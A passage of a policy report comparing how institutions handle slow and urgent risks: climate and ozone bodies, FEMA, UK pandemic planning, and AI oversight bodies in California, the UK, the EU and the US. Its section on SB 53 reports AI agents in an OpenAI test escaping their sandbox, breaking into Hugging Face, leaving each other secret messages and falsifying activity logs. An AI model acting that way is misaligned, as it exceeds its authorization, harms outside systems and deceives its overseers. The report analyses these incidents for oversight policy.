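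Cheap substitutes therefore probably explain most of why countries were willing to act. The treaty's design explains more of how quickly they acted and why poorer countries took part. It also let governments begin with a weak agreement and strengthen it later. They used the same institutions in 2016, when the Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which are CFC replacements that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The amendment could avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by 2100.

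### Climate science and the pace of decisions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which UN bodies set up in 1988, assesses research for the climate talks. Volunteer scientists review thousands of studies, and governments then approve the summary line by line. Their approval makes it hard for a government to reject the findings later, but the process is slow. The IPCC completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, and the final report of the current round is due by late 2029. The Paris Agreement requires a review of global progress every five years, with the next in 2028, and governments have argued about whether the IPCC's main reports should be ready for it.

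The IPCC can work faster on a narrower subject. In December 2015, governments requested a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, and they received it in October 2018. The ozone panels publish full assessments every four years, only somewhat more often than the IPCC published its early ones, so speed alone cannot explain why the ozone treaty worked better than the climate agreements.

The ozone and climate systems differ more in what happens after a report comes out. The ozone panels advise an annual meeting that can change a binding limit, by majority vote if necessary, and their yearly technical reports address the options that governments are considering. Under its rules, the IPCC does not recommend policies. The climate talks decide by consensus, because governments have never agreed on voting rules, so a few determined countries can block a decision. Vanuatu asked for help with sea-level rise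 in 1991, a year after the IPCC's first assessment had projected it. By the time governments agreed to create a loss-and-damage fund in 2022, the IPCC had completed four more assessments and most of a sixth, so faster reports would hardly have shortened the delay.

AI changes within months, so it needs more frequent reports. The reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report, which a later section covers, are both meant to appear yearly. But an annual report can be ignored as easily as one that takes seven years, unless someone has to answer it. The UK's Climate Change Committee has far fewer scientists than the IPCC, but ministers have to reply to its recommendations every year.

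## How long-term work is lost, and what protects it

Ministers' yearly answers to the Climate Change Committee would end if the committee were abolished, and any other body that works on a slow risk could be abolished too. A government can also lose long-term work without abolishing the body that does it. It can merge an agency into a larger department with other priorities, as the United States did with FEMA before Hurricane Katrina, or move the planners to something more urgent, as Britain did before COVID-19.

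### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

In 1997, FEMA began putting more money and official attention into reducing disaster damage in advance, according to Government Executive's *Cuts to disaster mitigation program questioned in wake of hurricane response* (2005). Its new Project Impact program gave communities grants to identify and reduce their hazards. Kauai County in Hawaii, for example, received $300,000 and planned to spend nearly a third of it on a study of every hazard on the island, the local newspaper The Garden Island reported. Project Impact cost about $25 million a year and was the smaller of FEMA's two main mitigation programs, which together committed about $2.3 billion between 1996 and 2001, according to GAO.

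President George W. Bush proposed abolishing Project Impact in his first budget, in early 2001. Senator Daniel Akaka (2001), in *FEMA’s Project Impact II*, quoted the official reason, that the program "has not proven effective". At almost the same time, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck the Seattle area. Seattle had been one of the first cities in the program and had used it to strengthen buildings. According to Truthout's *FEMA During the Bush Years*, the mayor was soon on television talking about the city's part in the program.

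The earthquake is weaker evidence for Project Impact than its supporters suggested. The program was less than four years old, and the earthquake was deep underground, which limited the shaking at the surface. FEMA's director, Joe Allbaugh, was defending a budget that ended the program when he told Congress that the region had escaped serious losses because local leaders had passed building codes 20 to 30 years earlier. His explanation is probably closer to the truth, but it is also a good argument for starting such work early.

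Nobody had good evidence on whether mitigation saved money. A senator's statement in the Congressional Record (2002) called putting a dollar value on mitigation a "difficult and ill-defined task". The National Institute of Building Sciences did not publish its first large study of FEMA's mitigation grants, including some from Project Impact, until 2005. The study estimated that the grants saved an average of $4 for each dollar spent.

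Some federal funding for disaster prevention survived the end of Project Impact. Congress had authorized such grants in a 2000 law and kept funding them under another name. Project Impact was easier to drop because it was FEMA's own initiative.

FEMA lost its independence in March 2003, when it joined the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress had created after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, notes that several studies had proposed merging FEMA into a larger security body before the attacks. A single department could in principle prepare for a bomb and a hurricane with the same staff and equipment, but terrorism took priority. The department moved preparedness grants out of FEMA. In July 2005, the month before Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast, Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that FEMA's remaining preparedness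 work would go to a separate directorate.

Both houses of Congress investigated the poor response. The House inquiry's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, found that FEMA had been damaged as preparedness was separated from its other work, experienced professional staff left, and its emergency teams became less ready. Emergency managers on the Gulf Coast told the inquiry that FEMA had become less capable since joining the department. Losing the grants also weakened FEMA's relations with state and local officials, because it had less to offer them between disasters.

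The Senate inquiry's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, includes testimony from Michael Brown, FEMA's director at the time. Brown said he had told President Bush after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami that FEMA could not respond to a catastrophe that large. He also said he had repeatedly asked senior White House officials for more money and staff. Brown had an obvious interest in blaming the department, and the senators also criticized his leadership.

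The merger does not explain everything that went wrong. FEMA had also responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent, and it was not responsible for the levees that failed in New Orleans. But the investigators argue convincingly that splitting preparedness from response gave the people who would have to work together in a hurricane less practice at doing so, and this did not require anyone to decide that hurricanes no longer mattered.

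### British pandemic planning before COVID-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public investigation led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, in July 2024. It found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza. It was mainly about coping with widespread illness and death, and included little about using mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine to prevent a virus from spreading. Officials never properly updated the strategy, and ministers largely abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived.

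Two exercises in 2016 gave planners chances to notice the problem. In February, Exercise Alice tested the response to the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, and participants raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. In October, a much larger exercise, Cygnus, simulated an influenza pandemic and produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, several months into the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of them.

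One reason was that the government had moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. The board that oversaw work on pandemic influenza did not meet for about a year from November 2018. A committee of ministers that dealt with threats and emergencies had last met in 2017, and Boris Johnson's government formally removed it from the list of cabinet committees in July 2019.

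The decision to move the staff was defensible at the time, because a no-deal exit had a date and could have interrupted supplies of food and medicine. Michael Gove, a minister who had led the planning, told the inquiry that this planning had also prepared the government for other crises. He was partly right, since it improved officials' knowledge of medical supply chains and gave them practice in managing an emergency, but it did not give Britain a plan to trace the contacts of infected people.

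Brexit explains only part of the failure. The 2011 strategy was already old when Brexit planning began, and the ministerial committee had already stopped meeting. The inquiry also criticized groupthink among advisers and a system of overlapping bodies so complicated that it was hard to know who was in charge. Even with all its staff, the pandemic team might only have written a better plan for influenza. Protecting the team's staff from diversion would have given them time to plan, but someone outside the team also needed to ask whether they were planning for the right threat.

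### Expert panels in place of a statutory body

The inquiry therefore recommended an independent body, set up by law, to advise the governments of the UK on preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. It would assess the state of planning and recommend improvements. Hallett wanted it to start work within a year, without waiting for Parliament to pass the law.

The UK government (2025) agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny, but said a new statutory body was unnecessary because the National Audit Office, a committee of MPs and the government's own expert panels already examined its work. Instead, the Cabinet Office would instruct the UK Resilience Academy, a government training organization, to convene panels on the largest risks, one risk at a time. An outsider with relevant expertise would chair each panel. Members would read the plans, interview officials and make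 recommendations. The government planned a trial in late 2025 and intended the panels to start work in April 2026.

It promised to publish the panels' conclusions and report what it had done about them, unless security rules prevented this. But ministers have only promised to answer the panels, whereas the law obliges them to answer the Climate Change Committee. The Cabinet Office also decides whether to convene the panels at all, so a government busy with another crisis could let them lapse without a vote in Parliament.

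Several of the other reforms have the same weakness. In July 2024, the prime minister set up a new committee of ministers on resilience. It does roughly the same job as the one Johnson's government disbanded, and a later prime minister could disband it just as easily. The government has also promised to hold large national exercises every year from 2026 to 2030, and to publish their lessons within about 12 months unless there is a good reason not to. This should make exercises harder to forget, but publishing lessons would not have been enough to get the other 14 recommendations from Cygnus completed. Someone independent would also have had to go back every year and list what remained undone.

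The government's case against a new statutory body is reasonable in one respect, because the inquiry complained that there were already too many organizations. Parliament could avoid much of the duplication by giving the panels a legal basis instead. A short law could require the government to convene them and ministers to reply to them, and could set how often they review each risk.

### Two Australian climate bodies

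Australia offers a rare test of how well a legal basis protects an institution, because one government tried to close two climate bodies at about the same time. Julia Gillard's Labor government had created the Climate Commission, led by the scientist Tim Flannery, by executive decision in 2011 to explain climate science to the public. The Climate Change Authority, which advised on emissions targets, began work in 2012 under an act of Parliament.

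Tony Abbott won the September 2013 election after promising to repeal Labor's carbon tax. The day after taking office, his government closed the Climate Commission, saying this would save up to A$1.6 million a year. Within days, Flannery and his colleagues relaunched it as a charity, the Climate Council, and the public donated about A$1 million to keep it going.

The government could not close the authority in the same way, because doing so required Parliament to repeal the act. The lower house agreed, but the Senate refused in March 2014. In June, the mining businessman Clive Palmer, whose new party was about to hold crucial votes in the Senate, said the party would vote to keep the authority. Parliament repealed the carbon tax the next month, and the authority survived.

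The act did not protect the authority's ability to do its job. The government cut its funding, its staff shrank to around ten people, and several members resigned. But the authority still existed when Labor returned to power in 2022. A new law made it the government's adviser on targets and required the minister to publish reasons for rejecting its advice. In 2025, the authority recommended cutting emissions by 62 to 70 percent from 2005 levels by 2035, and the government adopted that target.

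The charity has arguably been the more prominent of the two, and no minister can close it. However, it depends on donors, has no special right to see official data, and cannot make the government reply. Charitable status let the commission keep speaking publicly, but without the place in government that the act preserved for the authority.

Comparing only two bodies cannot isolate the effect of the act. Senators may have thought an adviser on targets was more important than a body that explained science, and Palmer could easily have decided the other way. The value of a statute also depends on how hard it is to repeal. Abbott did not control the Senate, whereas a British government with a large majority in the House of Commons could probably repeal the Climate Change Act.

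### What the 2006 law protected

When Congress gave FEMA its all-hazards mandate after Katrina, it also tried to prevent the agency from losing its work to the department again. The protections are in the U.S. Code's *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency*:

- The department must keep FEMA as a distinct entity.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions, or its ability to carry them out, unless a later law specifically allows it.
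- The department may not divert FEMA's assets, functions or missions to the continuing use of its other units, although it can borrow staff if this does not weaken FEMA.
- The secretary's general power to reorganize the department does not apply to FEMA.

These rules respond to what happened before Katrina, when Chertoff could plan to move preparedness out of FEMA without a new law. They faced their hardest test after Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025. Within days, he threatened to get rid of FEMA. The administration fired Cameron Hamilton, FEMA's acting head, after he publicly opposed the idea (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA*). His successor, David Richardson, tried to dismantle the agency but later told Hersher (2026, *He tried to eliminate FEMA*) that the administration had abandoned that goal. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed Hamilton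 as FEMA's permanent head.

In late 2025, senior department officials told FEMA to submit a plan to halve its staff. The department had also taken control of contracts for the on-call teams who make up about 40 percent of FEMA's workforce. CNN's *Judge rules Trump administration order to fire FEMA staffers was illegal* (2026) explains that these employees normally served for two to four years and nearly always had their contracts renewed. The department limited renewals to 180 days, and in January 2026 it told FEMA to let some contracts expire.

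Labor unions sued, and in September 2026 Judge Susan Illston ruled the staffing plan unlawful. According to ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026), she found that the 2006 law left decisions about staffing levels to FEMA, and that the 50 percent figure appeared "as if pulled from thin air". She did not order a remedy, but told the two sides to discuss one. SEJ's *FEMA Could Still Lose More Jobs Despite Court Ruling* (2026) notes that her ruling left other cuts in place.

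| Action after January 2025 | Outcome | Effect of the 2006 law |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to eliminate FEMA | The administration dropped it | Probably an obstacle, because the secretary needed Congress to change the law |
| Plan to halve the staff | It never went ahead in full, and a judge ruled it unlawful | Gave the unions a case, but the ruling came after the threat had receded |
| Cancellation of BRIC | A judge overturned it | Gave the states a case, which took them months to win |
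| Hiring freeze and incentives to leave | Thousands of people left | Little visible effect |
| Withdrawal of FEMA's strategic plan | FEMA still had no replacement in August 2026 | None, apparently |
| Use of temporary leaders | FEMA had four by July 2026 | None in practice, although the law calls for an administrator whom the Senate has confirmed |

GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) counts more than 4,300 departures from FEMA in fiscal year 2025, 55 percent more than the year before. FEMA also hired about 2,900 people that year, but new staff could not immediately replace the lost experience. Frank's *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress* (2026) reports that FEMA had 20,300 employees by June 2026, 22 percent fewer than in January 2025.

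FEMA was short of staff long before the cuts. At the start of fiscal year 2022, it had about 35 percent fewer disaster workers than it needed. After two hurricanes in the fall of 2024, only 4 percent of its main field workforce was available to deploy. The figure was higher, at 15 percent, when floods in Texas killed more than 130 people in July 2025, so a low number on a given day does not prove that the cuts caused it. The 2006 law forbids the secretary to reduce FEMA's capability, but it sets no minimum staffing level against which a court could measure a reduction.

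FEMA's long-term work seems to have had the least protection in practice. The agency withdrew its strategic plan in May 2025, then waited another year for reform recommendations from a council Trump had appointed, according to NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says* (2026). Without a plan, managers had no agreed basis for deciding how many people FEMA would need in five years. When an acting head began rebuilding the agency in 2026, he restarted hiring and training with a focus on operations, which was sensible before a hurricane season but again put immediate work ahead of long-term work.

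Enforcement was slow as well. A court can act only after someone sues, and by then employees have found other jobs and towns have lost partners for their projects. The shutdown of FEWS NET, the famine-warning network, showed that even a temporary interruption can leave lasting gaps. Judges also need records, and Illston found that Karen Evans, a former acting head of FEMA, had intentionally let messages relevant to the case be deleted automatically.

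The law also restrains the secretary, but the president still decides which disasters qualify for federal aid. In July 2026, Trump turned down requests from four states that met the federal criteria, all with Democratic governors, according to Frank. Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026) reports that in October, FEMA's head told states to build up their reserves and handle most disasters without federal help. Fewer disaster declarations would also mean less money for prevention, because both FEMA's main mitigation grants and the BRIC set-aside depend on them. A president could therefore shrink FEMA's long-term work considerably without closing any offices.

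### When a protected body should close

The obvious objection to these protections is that they also preserve bodies nobody needs. In *Last Chance*, Richardson (2026) calls FEMA's headquarters a "jobs program" and says it has about 6,000 staff. He says his team studied the question twice and concluded that at most 1,000 employees and contractors would be enough to do everything the law requires of headquarters. Richardson wanted to dismantle the agency, so his estimate is hardly neutral. But people who don't want to close FEMA have also complained for years that it distributes aid too slowly and pays for minor disasters that states could afford.

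Political scientists disagree about how often public bodies outlive their purpose. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal organizations that existed in 1923 were still operating 50 years later. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had closed by 1997. The studies used different samples and definitions, so both could be right. Lewis also found that a change in political control was one of the main causes of closure. If so, many agencies close because their opponents have won an election, whether or not their work is still needed.

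Some bodies can have a closing date from the start. The American council that coordinated preparations for the year 2000 computer bug had finished its job by the spring of 2000. Slow risks rarely have such a predictable end. A sunset clause, which ends a body automatically unless lawmakers renew it, would be a poor fit for a body that handles them, because opponents could close it just by delaying the vote. In a year with a serious emergency, lawmakers might not find time to vote even if most of them supported renewal.

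A better rule would require regular independent reviews, after which the body would continue unless lawmakers voted to close it. Anyone proposing a large cut would first have to publish an analysis of which functions were no longer necessary, or who else would perform them. GAO has asked Congress to consider a version of this for FEMA, which would have to draw on a proper workforce plan for major staffing decisions and report to Congress before each hurricane season. The Bush administration could still have ended Project Impact under such a rule, but it would have had to show why it thought the program was ineffective.

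The 2006 law protects FEMA's functions and its ability to perform them, so the agency can still merge offices or drop a program that doesn't work. A law that fixed the number of employees or named particular programs would be easier to enforce, but it could lock in a strategy as outdated as Britain's 2011 influenza plan. A compromise is to protect the duty and a minimum budget for it, and let the body change its methods after each review.

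Before a disaster, the reviewers could judge such a body only by inspecting its work directly, for example by running an unannounced exercise or counting the unfinished recommendations from the last exercise.

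## How AI oversight bodies now handle urgent and slow risks

In California, the agency that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires also takes reports of dangerous AI incidents. Most other AI oversight bodies belong to departments that promote science, technology or trade. They have far more technical experts than California's agency, but outside the European Union they have hardly any legal power.

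### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A company qualifies if it uses more than 10^26 calculations to train such a model, and has extra duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, sets several deadlines:

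- A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- Large developers must send OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule.
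- From January 1, 2027, OES must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies.
- By the same date, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update three of the law's definitions.

Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year.

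A developer could satisfy the 24-hour rule by calling the police, and OES might not hear about the danger for another two weeks. The summaries of internal use are more promising, because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the public would otherwise learn little about the risks during that time. But the summaries are confidential, and both they and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests.

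SB 53 covers only acute risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires "a single incident" that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither the loss of a million jobs over ten years nor the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would qualify.

### Two positions in a disaster agency

Cal OES runs its reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's response to cyberattacks. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites both developers and the public to submit reports. The agency has staff on call and knows how to bring police, utilities and hospitals together. It also has no duty to promote the AI industry, which is unusual among bodies in this field.

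However, OES has few people for its SB 53 work. The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions, including $618,000 and two positions for SB 53, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same proposal would give OES three positions to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million.

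Two people can run a portal and read a few reports, but they could not check a large developer's claims about its own models, and SB 53 does not require them to. OES must review the reports that developers send, and may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law gives it no power to make a developer change or stop anything.

### The break-in that did not count

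In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had directed them to attack it. On August 10, two committees of the State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether OES had received any reports through its portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, replied that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

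Snow did not say which words of the law excluded it. The definition has four categories, and three of them require actual harm.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the July break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or changing or stealing them, with death or injury as a result | No, because there were no reported deaths or injuries |
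| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Apparently not, because the known damage was far below the law's thresholds |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because OpenAI lost control but there were no reported deaths or injuries |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguably |

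The words "death or bodily injury" therefore largely determine which incidents qualify. Only the fourth category covers a near miss, and the case for applying it is fairly strong. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that some agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing hacking ability at the time, and it seems a stretch to call that a test designed to elicit deception of OpenAI.

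The remaining phrase is "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 gives no way to measure the increase, and the developer makes the first judgment about its own model. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office was more cautious than Snow. Its *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether the break-in, or any other incident in the past year, met the threshold.

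Lawmakers had narrowed the definition to answer the bill's opponents. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from just before the bill passed, lists this among other changes made for the same reason. Lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrowed categories cover an incident only after it has caused harm, a weakness they share with famine declarations, which come only after people have started to die.

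California's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. It does not cover "critical safety incident", which determines what those companies must report, so it cannot correct that definition. This leaves a gap like the one in Malawi, where nobody had the job of checking whether farmers still grew the maize in the insurer's model.

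OES might not have learned of the incident much sooner under a broader definition either. The agents' hacking began on July 9 and OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). A 15-day deadline counted from July 9 would have expired on July 24, three days after the announcement. An earlier warning would have been more useful. Snow told the hearing that OpenAI had detected similar behavior in the weeks before the attack but had not fixed the problem in time.

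An OES spokesperson defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident to the state. This concern is reasonable because OES has two positions for the work, and under a broad definition its staff could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. Bauer-Kahan also said at the hearing that the state had probably learned more from the companies' voluntary disclosures than it would from SB 53. After OpenAI's announcement, for example, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test records and reported three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems.

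But a company that volunteers information can decide what to leave out. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the break-in only if they limited themselves to events between June 26 and July 13 and did not assess how well its safeguards had worked. The company had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that autonomous agents linked to OpenAI had hijacked a German website that month, an incident the company had not disclosed.

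In November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, claiming it had failed to secure and monitor its models properly during testing. A lawsuit can establish what happened and punish negligence, but it is a slow way for emergency officials to learn about a danger.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether those models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, to have yearly outside audits, and to have a way to shut the models down. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public a false sense of security. Eight of California's members of Congress had also written to oppose it, calling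 the risks "hypothetical".

Wiener now believes that SB 1047 would have covered the July break-in. This is plausible, because a safety incident under the bill did not have to involve harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an incident, and incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But a company could have argued about what "demonstrably" meant, as it can now argue about "materially". The audits might have made more difference, because they would have given an outsider a reason to look at OpenAI's testing before anything went wrong.

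Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) became the basis for the new law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's purpose as gathering evidence. AI changes so quickly that a government can lock in bad rules by acting early or expose the public to serious harm by waiting, so SB 53 makes companies disclose information that lawmakers can use later. They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They also think California needs to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, a considerable gap in a law meant to gather evidence.

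### California's plans for a stronger law

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to consult OES and national experts and recommend changes within two months. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* lists four ideas to examine:

- placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories of large developers;
- having independent organizations verify the safety documents that developers must file;
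- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would test regularly;
- extending the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incidents and would need a verified way to shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The requirements for independent testing and a way to shut down models resemble parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

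The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This is the report's only major recommendation about a process that builds up over time. The state could use the power before anything went wrong, but it would first have to decide how to measure self-improvement and how much to allow.

None of these recommendations is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom did sign two related laws in September 2026. One creates a system for approving independent verification organizations, and the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria. The other creates a register of AI auditors, which the state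 has until December 2027 to set up.

Lawmakers introduced several bills on December 7. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about one. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 calculations. That should bring in capable models that companies have learned to train with less computation.

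A second bill, SB 27, would limit the computing power that developers can use for self-improvement, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Developers would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety research and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures. OES could restrict a model's release. Unlike SB 53, the bill would give officials published monthly figures to track, though still none on jobs or public trust.

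The state could order a company to shut down a model on its own servers, but not the copies that other people were running. At the August hearing, a program leader from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory explained that some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and cannot later monitor or withdraw those copies.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the department for science and technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and cannot demand access, impose a fine or block a release.

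The institute's strength is expertise. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, over 100 times the money proposed for SB 53 at OES, though testing models costs much more than running a reporting portal. The institute can also work quickly. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Six days later, the institute published its own evaluation of the model's hacking abilities.

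When ministers renamed the institute, they said it would concentrate on security threats and not on bias or freedom of speech. It has still kept studying some slow effects. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, included a survey in which about a third of British respondents had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year. A survey like this, repeated every year, could become an indicator of a chronic risk. But no law requires ministers to respond to the institute's findings, whereas they must respond to the Climate Change Committee.

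### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, set up within itself in early 2024, has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

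The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

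| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The July break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under this code, even though nobody was hurt. It might not qualify, because the Act applies to models on the European market and one of the two models in OpenAI's test was an unreleased prototype.

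The Act also allows a panel of up to 60 independent scientists from outside the Commission to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but it would find the alert awkward to ignore.

The legal definition of systemic risk is broad enough to include slow harm, since it covers negative effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole". In practice, the code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation would often build up slowly. Developers must also consider other risks, but they have much more freedom to decide which ones matter.

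The AI Office promotes AI as well as enforcing rules on it. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, some of whom fund research and encourage European companies to adopt AI. It pays for the office largely from an existing program for digital technology. The British and American institutes have a similar conflict of interest because they belong to departments that want their AI industries to grow. OES does not have this conflict, but it also lacks the specialists who come with such a department.

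### The US center and proposals in Congress

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute after an executive order in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its name and priorities. Its new instructions emphasized "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems, but did not include slow effects on work or politics.

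Like its British counterpart, the center was created without its own statute and tests American models through voluntary agreements. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024, a small fraction of the British budget. Lutnick could redirect its work without asking Congress, whereas the 2006 law restricts what the Secretary of Homeland Security can do to FEMA.

In December 2024, a group of senators including Mitt Romney introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an oversight office in the Commerce Department. The office would have had the authority to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before their release. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when Congress's term ended.

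In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a testing program at the Department of Energy. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options including nationalization if developers approached superintelligence.

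The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" is unusually broad. It includes loss of control, threats to infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets. Few other proposals put sudden and slow harms in the same definition. However, "incident" is an odd term for the erosion of a labor market, and the bill does not specify how much erosion would count.

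The bill mainly regulates the release of a system outside the company, so the fine would probably not have applied to OpenAI's July test. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill itself will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

Some critics of the current system don't want states to fill the gap. Ro Khanna, one of the House members who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he stood by his opposition because he would prefer a federal institute that could regulate how companies train their models.

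### Two international scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing in AI to the climate panel's assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who contribute to it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides its staff. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and its full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The second edition covers misuse and malfunctions, as well as AI's effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Because its writers found a yearly schedule too slow, they published two shorter updates in the fall of 2025.

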